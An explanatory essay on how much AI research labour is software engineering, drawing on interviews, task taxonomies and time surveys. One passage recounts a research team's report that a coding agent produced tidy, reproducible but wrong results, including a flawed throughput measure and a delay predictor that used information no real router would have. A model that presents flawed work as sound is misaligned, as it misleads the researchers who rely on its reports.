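# How Much of AI Research Work Is Software Engineering

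## How an AI research project proceeds

AI research and development, the work of making and improving AI models, consists partly of forming ideas, choosing experiments and interpreting results. The rest is software engineering, which means writing and debugging code and maintaining the machines that run it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes how the company uses its Claude models in its own research, makes a similar distinction. The engineering share is the fraction of research labour spent on software engineering. Research labour is the working time of everyone at a company who develops and improves models, including the people who build its research infrastructure. The engineering share depends on the date and on how engineering is defined, so a figure is hard to interpret without both.

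Most of these models are large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text split into short pieces, called tokens, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Training sets the parameters. A program feeds text to the model, measures how far off its predictions were (the loss), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens, and the whole process is called a training run. Training runs use specialised chips, sometimes thousands at once. The computing power these chips supply for experiments, training and running models is called compute. Researchers use evaluations to find out what a trained model can do. An evaluation is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

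### A cheaper kind of attention

The following project is invented, but its steps match what working researchers have described. A researcher at an AI company suspects that her team's models use too much compute on attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. In standard attention, the model compares each token with itself and every earlier token. A text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. A text of 8,000 tokens needs about 32 million comparisons, which the model repeats in each of its dozens of layers.

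Her idea is to let each token look back over only the nearest 1,000 positions, which cuts the number of comparisons to about 7.5 million, less than a quarter of the original number. Information from further back can still reach a token, because each layer works on the output of the layer below. Whatever a token picked up from 1,000 places back in one layer can travel up to another 1,000 in the next. It is hard to say in advance whether enough of it gets through. If these comparisons make up a fifth of the computation in a training run, cutting three quarters of them saves only about 15% of the total, though that is still worthwhile on a large run.

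She plans a test, because arguing about it with colleagues would be a poor guide. Intuition can be wrong, as Hugging Face, a company that publishes open AI models, shows in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), its account of training a model called SmolLM3. Adding scientific papers to the training data can make small models worse, even though the papers sound like excellent training text.

The plan starts from a baseline, meaning a model and training set-up that already work. Two small models will train on the same text with the same settings, and only the attention will differ. Researchers call this kind of controlled comparison an ablation. She also decides beforehand what would count as success. Hugging Face's team treated a change as "derisked" once testing showed that it either improved the abilities they cared about or brought another benefit, such as speed or lower memory use, without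 hurting performance beyond an acceptable limit. Attention that uses less compute can only qualify in the second way, so she has to set the limit. She will accept a loss at most half a percent worse and no drop on an evaluation that asks about a fact planted early in a long document, since a short window ought to fail there first.

### Code, bugs and training runs

All this has taken two days. The code change sounds small too, but it has to fit into a large program. Nanotron, the training software that Hugging Face used, has about 15,000 lines in its core, and the older Megatron-LM has 93,000. Her first version makes the model ignore everything outside the window. It works but saves no computation, because the chips still compute all 32 million comparisons and then discard most of them. To reduce the computation, she has to rewrite the low-level routine so that it skips the unneeded comparisons.

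In interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, Owen (2024, *Automation of AI R&D*) found a distinction between two kinds of engineering work. Prototype engineering produces the first working version of an experiment, while performance engineering reworks existing code to improve something measurable, such as speed.

Some bugs stop the program with an error message and take her an hour to fix. Worse bugs let it keep running. Suppose she has placed the window one position too far along, so that each token can draw on the token after it. The model can then copy the answer it should be predicting, and the loss falls to what looks like an excellent result. Only someone who knows roughly what the loss should be will suspect a bug. One of Owen's interviewees expected about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method.

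The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) describes a silent bug in a full-scale training run at Hugging Face. The team had split a 3-billion-parameter model across several chips, and each chip should have used its own random seed, the number that determines its random choices. The code gave them all the same seed. The run didn't crash, but the model performed worse than the team expected. By the time they found the cause, the run had processed 1 trillion of its eventual 11 trillion tokens, and they had to start again.

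Once her code passes its checks, the researcher needs chips. At a large company she shares them with everyone else, and a scheduling program decides whose job runs when. One person in Owen's study described painstakingly keeping a spreadsheet of training jobs for this purpose. Interviewees who worked on small experiments hardly mentioned this stage, but those who worked on large ones found it a serious challenge, so the amount of engineering in a project depends a good deal on its size. She launches four runs, two with the old attention and two with the new. The two runs in each pair use different random seeds, which gives her some idea of how much results differ by luck alone.

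The runs take four days, and somebody has to watch them. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides the field into more than sixty tasks and treats monitoring, which means catching problems as they emerge and fixing them, as a separate kind of work. During the SmolLM3 run, training slowed down. The team moved the training text onto disks inside the machines, but the speed kept dropping. They eventually traced the remaining fault to the program that supplied the text, which was building an index that grew with every step. The problem had nothing to do with the model's design, but the experiment would have taken far longer without the fix.

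When her own runs finish, the new attention matches the old on ordinary text but does clearly worse on long documents. The window may be too short, the whole idea may lose something that matters, or there could be another bug. She checks the code again, finds nothing, and tries a compromise in which every sixth layer keeps full attention. This reduces the expected saving to about 13%, and she has to write new code, fix new bugs and train for another four days.

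Owen's interviewees described their work this way. An error or surprising result partway through an experiment starts a smaller cycle of guessing and testing within the larger one, and the smaller cycle sometimes changes the original question. In this example, the long-document failure changed the question from "does a short window work?" to "how many layers need full attention?" It is hard to say whether the hours she spent tracking down the failure were debugging or research.

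The second version passes. She and her managers now have to decide whether to put it into the company's next large model, and they have no formula for doing so. Hugging Face's team warn that promising results from small experiments sometimes fail to carry over to larger ones. They had faced a similar choice over a different efficiency measure, grouped-query attention, which cuts the memory a model needs while it is running. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* reports that grouped-query attention matched the standard mechanism in tests on a 3-billion-parameter model with 100 billion tokens of text. The team adopted it for the full run, with about 110 times as much text. The researcher might run one more test at an intermediate size, or decide that the compute would be more useful elsewhere. People in the field use the term "research taste" for skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

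So far she has written all the code herself. In 2026 she would probably give much of it to a coding agent, an AI system that can inspect files, run commands, and write and correct code over many steps with little or no help. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) contrasts such tools with chatbots, which answer a question and leave the user to act. She would describe the window in a paragraph, and the agent would edit the routine, test it, fix what failed and perhaps launch the small runs.

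In 2024, Owen described almost the same job to the interviewees as a possible test for AI. The AI would replace the attention in an existing program with a sparse kind, which skips most of the comparisons, then train the model a little further and measure the result. The systems available then could not do this. Two years later, Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

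### Why the engineering share matters

In the invented project the original idea may have taken an afternoon. Code, bugs and training runs took weeks. If real projects look like this, and if agents can take over the engineering, then AI research ought to go faster. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Engineering is a large part of research labour.
2. AI can do that engineering.
3. The labour saved turns into more research, or faster research.
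4. Neither ideas nor compute then holds progress back.

Therefore, automating coding speeds up AI progress.

The share of AI research work that is software engineering matters because better models would include better coding agents, which would do more of the engineering for the next models. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe this feedback loop as one way automation could accelerate research on both AI capabilities and safety. They add that a shortage of compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could weaken the effect, but they think at least some speed-up is plausible.

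The premises are all matters of degree. Engineering might take 40% of the hours or 80%, and agents might reliably do half of it or nearly all of it. So the argument can hold for a modest speed-up without holding for a dramatic one.

On the first premise, everyone Owen interviewed described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. This doesn't tell us what share of the time they take, and any figure would depend on whether tasks such as watching a run count as engineering. Hours are also a poor guide to importance, since a perfectly engineered experiment can teach a researcher nothing if the question is dull. Six of the eight interviewees stressed how much planning and the choice of hypothesis matter, although these seemed to take little dedicated time.

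The second premise has to cover silent bugs as well as writing code. If an agent misplaces the attention window and reports an impressive result, the researcher may lose more time than she saved. Four of Owen's interviewees raised the general problem that people have to inspect unreliable work, and slow inspection can cancel the benefit. An agent that is right nine times out of ten helps a lot if its mistakes show up at once, but much less if they surface after a trillion tokens.

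If the agent does get it right, her four-day training runs still take four days, so the project finishes sooner only by the time she would have spent on the code. She could use those hours to do more research by running a second project alongside the first, or she could spend them reading what the agent wrote. One of Owen's interviewees doubted that the time could really be saved, because researchers come to understand an unfamiliar experiment partly by writing it themselves and seeing every decision it involves. That objection seems strongest for new kinds of experiment and rather weak for a data-loading program that slows down as it runs.

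People disagree most about the fourth premise. A second project needs a second set of chips, and a company with ten times as many experiments ready to run does not automatically have ten times the compute. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a 900-fold increase in the thinking devoted to AI research. The main finding was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, the scarce input that limits the pace of everything else.

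Ideas could also run short if agents can build anything but cannot tell what is worth building. Anthropic responds that breakthroughs come years apart and that most progress between them is incremental, as researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this view, much progress needs no rare insight but does need many training runs, so the response addresses the worry about ideas more than the worry about compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) accepts part of the objection, saying that the company expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, with compute as a further limit.

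OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, and it now publishes figures on how its staff use coding agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. In November 2026 METR, an outside evaluator, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had redacted from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

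## Which tasks count as software engineering

Watching a training run can take up a good part of a researcher's week, though it involves little programming, and it is only one of several tasks that could fall on either side of the line. Three definitions cover most of the places where people draw the line, and each includes everything in the one before it:

- The narrow definition covers writing code and debugging it until it runs correctly.
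- The middle definition adds performance engineering, data pipelines and infrastructure. A data pipeline is a set of programs that collect, clean and deliver training data. Infrastructure means the machines and shared tools that many projects depend on.
- The broad definition adds launching training runs and monitoring them.

Performance engineering also involves writing code, so the boundary between the narrow and middle definitions depends on what the code is for. In the hypothetical attention project, writing the first working version counts under the narrow definition, while rewriting it to save computation counts only under the middle and broad ones. All three definitions exclude choosing questions, planning experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues.

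The 50-hour week below is invented too, and serves only to illustrate how much the choice of definition matters.

| Activity | Hours | Engineering under which definition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading papers and choosing a question | 4 | None |
| Planning experiments | 4 | None |
| Writing experiment code | 9 | Narrow, middle, broad |
| Debugging | 8 | Narrow, middle, broad |
| Speeding up a slow routine | 5 | Middle, broad |
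| Repairing the program that supplies training text | 4 | Middle, broad |
| Fixing shared tools | 2 | Middle, broad |
| Scheduling and launching runs | 3 | Broad |
| Watching runs and restarting failed ones | 4 | Broad |
| Interpreting results | 4 | None |
| Meetings and writing up | 3 | None |

Under the narrow definition, engineering takes 17 of the 50 hours, or 34%. Under the middle one it takes 28 hours (56%), and under the broad one 35 hours (70%).

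The argument that automating engineering speeds up AI progress works only if it defines engineering the same way when it claims that engineering is a large part of research labour and when it claims that AI can do it. The 70% figure supports the first claim, but agents that write and debug code well support the second only for the 34% of the week spent on those tasks. The other 36% goes to work like speeding up routines, repairing pipelines and rescuing failed runs, and whether agents can do that is a separate question.

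### Lists of research tasks

Economists who track automation usually break jobs into tasks. Their standard source in the United States is O\*NET, a government database that describes about 1,000 jobs. Its closest match to an AI researcher is *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, which has fifteen listed tasks. None of them mentions writing or debugging code. The nearest is "Design computers and the software that runs them", and another covers maintaining networks. At least six are management tasks, such as approving budgets and taking part in staffing decisions. Programming appears in a separate list of skills, but with no indication of how much time it takes.

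Epoch AI objects that O\*NET's fifteen tasks are far too broad to track the automation of AI research. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", and almost everything an AI engineer does involves software. The number of tasks that count as software engineering could therefore range from one to nearly all fifteen, depending on how strictly the reader defines the term. In fairness, O\*NET's designers set out to describe the whole US economy, and did so before large language models existed.

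Owen worked on a much smaller scale. He started with a published description of AI research as a cycle of experiments and used his interviews to add detail, ending up with four stages and eight tasks. The last column of this table shows which tasks count as software engineering under each of the three definitions.

| Stage | Task | Example | Narrowest definition that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
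| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | None |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning | Drawing up experiment plans | None |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering | Trying a change to a model's architecture | Narrow |
| Designing experiments | Performance engineering | Reducing memory use | Middle |
| Designing experiments | Debugging | Reproducing an error | Narrow |
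| Running experiments | Organising distributed training | Allocating compute | Broad |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Checking logs | Broad |
| Analysing results | Analysing results | Working out why a system behaves as it does | None |

In Owen's scheme, the stage called "designing experiments" consists entirely of engineering, while planning experiments falls under "creating hypotheses". Anyone who classified hours by stage name alone could mistake most of the coding for scientific work.

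Organising distributed training, which spreads a single run across many chips, also falls under two definitions. It includes investigating network and hardware faults, which the middle definition covers as infrastructure work, and submitting jobs, which only the broad definition covers. Outside the four stages, Owen's interviewees also talked about communication and studying other people's work. Studying includes reading other people's code, which programmers do a lot, although it is neither writing nor debugging.

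The Epoch task list is more detailed. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled it from a literature review and brainstorming, and sorted its tasks into six categories. OpenAI, which has used the list to classify what its coding agents do, summarises the categories roughly like this:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
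- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployment and outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

Individual tasks are fairly concrete. Examples include deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training (the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text), writing code for experiments, and writing a memo that summarises the main results.

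None of the six categories matches software engineering under any of the three definitions. Design combines research ideas with engineering specifications. Run has three parts. Monitoring runs is engineering only in the broad sense. Hardware operations, which keep large groups of machines healthy and busy, are infrastructure and so belong in the middle definition. Inference reliability engineering keeps models working for users, and much of it may not be research labour. The engineering share therefore has to come from individual tasks, not category totals.

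The list also rates each task from 0 to 5 on how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally convenient, for looking something up or polishing a write-up. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, but a person directs most of the work and reviews all of it. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction, while the person makes the decisions and joins the pieces. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves. At 5, it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

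In the attention project, the work would be at 3 if the researcher asked for the new routine one piece at a time and put the pieces together herself. It would be at 4 if she described the window in a paragraph, then corrected and approved the result.

The ratings are the compilers' judgements, which they call "quite subjective", and Epoch AI published them in a newsletter whose posts represent only their authors' views. The ratings also measure how much of a task AI does, not how much time the task took people, so a fully automated task might once have taken a person only ten minutes a month.

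For a similar reason, counting entries on the list would be a poor way to estimate the engineering share. Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task in two whenever they thought AI would take over its parts at very different times. They divided tasks that need research taste especially finely, because people disagree about those. That makes sense for tracking automation, but it adds entries for judgement regardless of how much time people spend on it.

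### Hard cases

Some tasks are hard to classify no matter how detailed the list is. One of Owen's interviewees said that when a saved model fails to load properly, he would train on a single machine, compare the result with what he expected, and then add back the other parts of the set-up step by step. This is debugging, but it uses the same method as an ablation experiment.

The main difference is what the answer is about. If the long-document failure in the attention project comes from a misplaced index, the researcher has learned something about her program. If it happens because short windows lose information, she has learned something about language models that other researchers would want to know even if they used completely different code. But she can't tell which it is until she has the answer, so in a daily diary she would probably record both as debugging.

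Suppose that three of the eight debugging hours in the invented week were spent on a fault that turned out to be a finding. Reclassifying those hours as research lowers the engineering share from 34% to 28% under the narrow definition, from 56% to 50% under the middle one and from 70% to 64% under the broad one. The change is noticeable but much smaller than the effect of switching definitions. Another of Owen's interviewees would give a figure for debugging only with the condition "if everything after the time it doesn't work counts as debugging".

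Building an evaluation divides more cleanly into engineering and research. The program that gives the model questions and adds up the score is ordinary code. Choosing the questions and deciding which answers count as correct are research, because those choices determine what the score means. For the test in which a fact appears early in a long document, writing the code might take a day and deciding how early to put the fact might take ten minutes, but the whole result could depend on that decision.

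Published classifications tend to count data work as engineering. Owen lists creating a dataset under prototype engineering and improving one under performance engineering, and the Epoch task list puts datasets in the same category as code. However, I am wary of treating all of this as software work.

A program that removes duplicate documents is part of a data pipeline, so it counts as software engineering under the middle definition. How much of the training text should be scientific papers is a research question, and Hugging Face's team found that the answer can be counterintuitive. Answering it takes experiments, which one of Owen's interviewees described as "tweaking the data mixture and seeing how things perform".

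Whether tuning settings such as the learning rate counts as software engineering depends on who chooses what to test. If a program tries fifty combinations, the person only launches and watches runs, which is engineering only in the broad sense. If the researcher works out which two settings are likely to matter and tests only those, that reasoning is part of choosing experiments.

Writing a fast GPU kernel is easier to classify. A GPU is the type of chip that most AI training uses, and a kernel is a low-level routine that runs on it. Writing a fast one is performance engineering, so it counts under the middle definition, but it isn't routine. One interviewee described reverse-engineering a chip's design to write faster code for it, and gave this kind of programming as an example of the deep reasoning that AI lacked in 2024. So a high engineering share doesn't mean that most of the work is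 easy to automate.

All these cases assume that someone can separate the code from the experiment. In *Lessons from using an AI coding agent in LLM systems research*, published in Computer Architecture Today, Vishakha Ramani of IBM describes a project in which that distinction broke down. The project was systems research on how to run finished language models efficiently for many users, not research on making better models.

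A language model first processes the whole input of a request, then generates the answer one token at a time. One chip can do both, but a long new input slows down the answers the chip is already generating. A separate chip can process the input instead, though the request may have to queue there and wait for a transfer. Ramani's team wanted a router, a program that would make this choice for every request. They expected to supply the research idea and leave the implementation and experiments to a coding agent.

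Some of the agent's results were wrong, even though they were tidy and reproducible. To test routers under a fair load, the team needed to know how many requests per second the simulated chips could sustain. The agent divided the number of finished requests by the length of the whole run, including the start and the period at the end when no new requests were arriving. By this measure, the system could not keep up with 3 requests per second but could keep up with 3.5. The team replaced this calculation with a count over the middle 80% of each run.

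In another mistake of this sort, a program for predicting delays had access to the length of the finished answer, which no real router would have in advance. A formula also added up overlapping waits, so in one example it gave 14 milliseconds instead of the correct 8.

The team compared its router with fixed rules, which send a set fraction of inputs to the separate chip. The method for choosing those fractions changed the conclusion. The agent first used the fractions that finished the most requests per second, but the study scored routers on the proportion of requests that met three speed targets. When the team chose the fractions by that score instead, the router's average lead fell from about 1.3 extra successful requests per hundred to 0.3.

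A time log would probably record the repair of the delay program as debugging, but the team also had to specify what a router may know when it acts, which is experiment design. They found the problem only because two programs that should have disagreed gave identical results. Computer Architecture Today gives one team's account of one project, with no record of hours, so it can't show how common this is. It does suggest that time spent checking an agent's work will be hard to classify. People will probably do more of that checking as agents write more of the code.

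### What to measure, and whose work to include

Working hours are difficult to observe. Owen suggested recording researchers' screens, but even with a recording, it is unclear how to count an hour in which someone reads a paper while monitoring a training run. Companies have better records of other things, but each gives a different estimate of how much of the work is software engineering.

Lines of code are easy to count, but OpenAI warns that they are hard to interpret because nobody is sure how the amount of code relates to research progress. They are also a poor guide to time spent, since a researcher can spend a week on a bug and fix it by changing one line. In its November 2026 report, OpenAI lists researchers' time among the inputs to research and lines of code among the outputs.

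In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that only a small part of a real machine-learning system is code that does the learning. Most of the rest collects and checks data, manages machines and delivers results. They suggested that a mature system might contain at most 5% learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which connects general-purpose software packages to the rest of the system. These percentages measure the amount of code rather than working time, since glue code can be quick to write and a system can accumulate it over many years.

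Tokens measure how much text a model produces. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but no researcher did 50 times as much engineering. Token counts also give more weight to tasks with long outputs. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence to write down, even after a week of thought, while a new data pipeline takes thousands of tokens.

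Working out which tasks the tokens were used for also requires classifying the logs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a national survey of American workers with measures based on chat logs. The log-based measures tended to put too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. The survey covers the whole workforce rather than AI companies in particular, but the same thing could easily happen with AI companies' logs, because a request to fix an error looks much the same whether the error is a typing mistake or the first sign of a finding.

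Agents' working time could also be counted. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If people spent half their time on engineering and agents spent all of theirs on it, engineering would take up 50% of human hours but about 88% of combined human and agent hours. Research labour here means people's time, so the engineering share in this example is 50%.

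The result also depends on whose time is counted. Suppose a team has one researcher who spends 30% of the week on engineering and four infrastructure engineers who each spend 90%. If they all work the same hours, engineering takes up 78% of the team's time. If the researcher earns $900,000 and each engineer earns $300,000, weighting by salary lowers the share to about 64%. O\*NET gives median pay of $140,910 for computer research scientists in 2024, but that figure covers an occupation of about 40,000 people and doesn't show pay differences within a team like this one.

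Seniority has a similar effect. Owen's more senior interviewees spent less time on engineering as they moved into managing other researchers, so a study that interviewed only team leaders would find a lower share than one that covered everybody on their teams. OpenAI, by contrast, applies "researcher" to any member of its research organisation, including some who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its median researcher may therefore rarely design an experiment.

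## What researchers say about their time

The simplest way to estimate the engineering share is to ask researchers how they spend their time. Owen asked eight of them in 2024, in the interviews that produced the eight-task list above. AI could not yet carry out a whole experiment then, so their answers are evidence about a baseline share, meaning the engineering share at a stated date before agents took over much of the coding.

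### Eight researchers in 2024

Owen invited people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences or had similar experience. He wanted people who had worked on new model designs and training methods, on improving models after their main training, or on building large models. He found them through recent papers, professional contacts and referrals.

Three of the eight worked, or had recently worked, at large AI companies. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Four had helped to develop large language models, three on training and one on evaluation. Six mostly did technical work themselves, and two described their jobs as mainly management.

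This way of recruiting probably misses some engineering. Research labour includes the people who keep the machines running, and they have less reason to publish at conferences than the people who run experiments. The sample is also small. Even a random sample of eight would have about a one-in-six chance of missing a way of working shared by a fifth of all researchers.

Each interview lasted an hour and was semi-structured, so Owen worked from a list of questions but could follow up on the answers. Interviewees spent 10 to 20 minutes walking through a typical day and describing their main tasks, another 10 to 20 minutes on predictions about automation, and 20 to 40 minutes on two proposed tests for AI systems. Owen then did a thematic analysis, going through the answers repeatedly to label recurring ideas and count how many people raised each one. His list had no question about what percentage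 of the week people spent on each task.

The result is a ranking of activities by time spent, with no figures for how much time each took. Engineering and debugging took a lot of time. Planning seemed to take little, though most interviewees thought it vital. One of them, Owen's Participant 3, explained that a dull choice of topic weakens all the work that follows.

Planning may well take more time than it seems to. Owen could not say how long it takes, because it overlaps with designing experiments and reading other people's work. A researcher who plans her next experiment while waiting for a test to finish will probably remember that time as debugging.

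Owen's two write-ups differ slightly on seniority. In the full report, as noted earlier, he found that senior interviewees spent less time on engineering. In the shorter summary, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), he says that engineering remained a core part of everyone's work even as they took on more planning and management. Both can be true if senior people spend fewer hours on engineering but never stop doing it. Participant 6 said that "most positions in AI nowadays are a combination of research and engineering", and that people who do no engineering are almost always managing people who do. The hours those managers spend supervising don't count as engineering under any of the three definitions, so a company's engineering share also depends on how many managers it has.

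The scale of the experiments also matters. Only two interviewees described running experiments as a job in its own right, but for both it was a big one. Participant 5 prepared batches of experiments, launched them and made sure that machine faults didn't stop them halfway through. Much of this person's work would never appear in a research paper because it consisted of dealing with problems in large computer clusters. Participant 1 described "babysitting training runs" as especially labour-intensive. The broad definition would give a much higher engineering share than the narrow one for people like these, but the two might be nearly the same for a graduate student who trains small models on one machine.

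### Where "half or more" comes from

Owen's report suggests that AI could automate half or more of some interviewees' current work, which is the closest it comes to a number. This suggestion comes mainly from the part of the interview about tests. Owen asked people to imagine an AI system that could, on its own, carry out a well-defined experiment, such as the sparse-attention task described earlier, and find and fix a timing fault in code that runs on GPUs. He then asked how much of their time such a system could save.

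Six of the eight expected at least one of these abilities to substantially affect their work. Few of them said how large the effect would be, and the figures he quotes refer to different things.

| Participant | Amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | Working time that AI would take over if it could carry out well-defined experiments |
| 4 | At least a month | Time spent trying variants of sparse attention |
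| 3 | About 70% | Part of coding time spent on debugging, if everything after the first failure counts |
| 8 | Hours or days in a project of several months | Time saved if AI could carry out well-defined experiments |

"Half or more" is Owen's reading of remarks like these. Nobody timed anything, and he describes the estimates himself as approximate and speculative.

Participant 3's figure is a share of coding time, so converting it to a share of the week requires knowing how much of the week went to coding. Debugging would take 42% of the week if coding took 60%, and 28% if coding took 40%.

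Participant 4's answer of 60% is more useful. An AI system can't take over 60% of someone's time unless they spend at least that much of it on the kind of work the system does, so 60% is a minimum for that person. The work includes launching training runs and reporting results as well as writing code, so the figure fits the broad definition much better than the narrow one.

Participant 8's low answer is weaker evidence about time use than it seems, because this person thought the sparse-attention example was too simple to represent real implementation work. Someone who spent 80% of the week on difficult code could have given the same answer. Five interviewees broadly agreed with Participant 4 about the value of an AI system that could run such experiments, and three with Participant 8. The two groups may have disagreed as much about what counts as a realistic test as about how they spend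 their days.

### What they expected by 2029

Owen also asked what AI would automate over the next five years. Two participants were extremely optimistic and expected agents to write code and run experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. One of them, Participant 7, thought a model might also manage the next training run. Four expected coding assistants to keep improving but to take over few tasks completely. The other two expected only a modest effect on AI research.

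Participant 1, one of the two pessimists, gave the lowest ceiling, saying that AI could raise productivity by 20 to 50% "at most". Owen summarises this as an extremely optimistic upper bound, but Participant 1 was talking only about AI that helps people work, as opposed to AI that replaces their labour. A 50% gain would cut the time needed for the same work by a third. Participant 1 did not expect agents to replace researchers' labour soon, but agreed that if they did, research could speed up suddenly.

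All eight researchers expected AI to automate coding and debugging before it automated forming hypotheses or interpreting results. They disagreed mainly about when AI would be able to do the engineering, and whether partial help would be worth much before then. Given what Anthropic reported about Claude in 2026, the two optimists now look closer to the truth about agents running experiments. Even if the other six were wrong about AI's progress, their accounts of how much time they spent debugging can still be accurate.

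### Coding and ideas in the 2025 interviews

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a larger set of interviews, held a year later in August and September 2025. Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers about ASARA, their abbreviation for "AI systems for AI R&D automation". Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies and four more had done so in the past, a clear improvement on the 2024 sample. The sample is still not neutral, because Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through papers and workshops on topics such as self-improving AI.

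None of the 14 main questions was about how people spend their time, so the interviews can't show what share of it goes to engineering. They do show how researchers categorise the work. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. A forecasting researcher at a non-profit organisation described one cluster of skills as choosing experiments, or research taste more generally, and the other as implementing them. Two people thought that AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

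Seventeen researchers described a path on which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently, and eventually makes discoveries. A scientist at a frontier company said that a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at machine-learning research, and Field and colleagues present this as the consensus view. A PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change the direction of the field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do that.

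What people say about how hard a task is to automate is weak evidence of how long it takes. The scientist might think that the skills behind good code carry over to choosing experiments, without thinking that research is nearly all engineering. The PhD student could spend 90% of the week on code and still hold the same opinion about ideas.

Coding also came up in eight interviews as a sign of progress to watch for. A professor in China suggested a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a library many researchers use to train models. The counts of fifteen, seventeen and eight depend on one person's reading of the transcripts. Field and colleagues note that the first author devised the categories alone, so they have no measure of how much a second reader would have agreed.

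### Researchers speaking under their own names

A few people at frontier companies have described their work publicly. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *leogao's Shortform* before the end of April 2025 that if you do new, cutting-edge research, you "will always spend most of your time fixing random stupid things". He had once blamed this on his own inexperience and assumed it would pass.

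On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024, Sholto Douglas, who was then working on Google's Gemini models, described a day's work as a cycle of having an idea, testing it at several sizes and working out what went wrong. He thought most people would be surprised by how much of the work is this last part. He said the work was not a matter of writing thousands of lines of code, and that software engineering was only "a little bit" of the barrier. He thought compute and research taste held his team back more than engineering did.

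Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, on the same programme, replied that this was true of the Gemini team but not of his own. He worked on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, and said a shortage of talented engineers was a big bottleneck there.

Gao and Douglas may disagree less than they seem to. Working out why an experiment failed is hard to classify in a time log, so Gao could call an afternoon of it "fixing stupid things" and Douglas could call it "interpreting". Douglas and Bricken were also talking about what limits their teams rather than how people spend their hours. Engineering could fill most of a team's week without being the bottleneck if the team had enough engineers.

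Douglas also said he had heard that Alec Radford, whom he credited with much of OpenAI's pioneering work, did most of his work in a Jupyter notebook, a tool for writing and running short pieces of code. Somebody else reportedly turned the results into code that the rest of the company could use. If so, a survey of Radford's week alone would miss much of the engineering that his ideas required.

OpenAI's *Discovering the minutiae of backend systems* (2022) profiles an engineer on the company's supercomputing team. Meetings took up most of Tuesday, and the engineer split the rest of the week between debugging and coding. Taken literally, this description means about 80% of the week was engineering under the middle definition. However, the engineer was describing a typical week from memory for a company profile, and counted writing design documents as coding.

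Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote his own code despite his senior role. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he wrote all of it by hand in a plain text editor until about a year before the interview. He said some experiments used to take him a week of coding and that AI now finishes them in a weekend. He didn't say how long he had spent deciding what to test, so we can't tell what share of the total time went to coding.

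### How software engineers spend their weeks

More detailed surveys of software engineers contradict accounts like the supercomputing engineer's, which suggest that people hired to write software spend nearly all their time on it.

Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States in June and July 2024 for *Time Warp*. They first interviewed 12 developers to draw up a list of 16 activities. They then asked each survey respondent how many hours they had spent on each activity over the last five working days, and what percentage of an ideal week they would give it.

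| Activity | Share of the actual week |
|---|---|
| Communication and meetings | 12% |
| Coding new features | 11% |
| Debugging | 9% |
| Designing new systems | 6% |
| Reviewing other people's code | 5% |

These are the five largest activities, and they add up to only 43%. The other eleven are presumably no bigger than 5% each, so they can't fill the remaining 57%. The figures are therefore probably medians (the middle answer for each activity), which don't have to add up to 100%. With that caveat, coding and debugging together took about a fifth of the time. Even in their ideal week, developers wanted to spend only about 20% on coding and 15% on designing systems.

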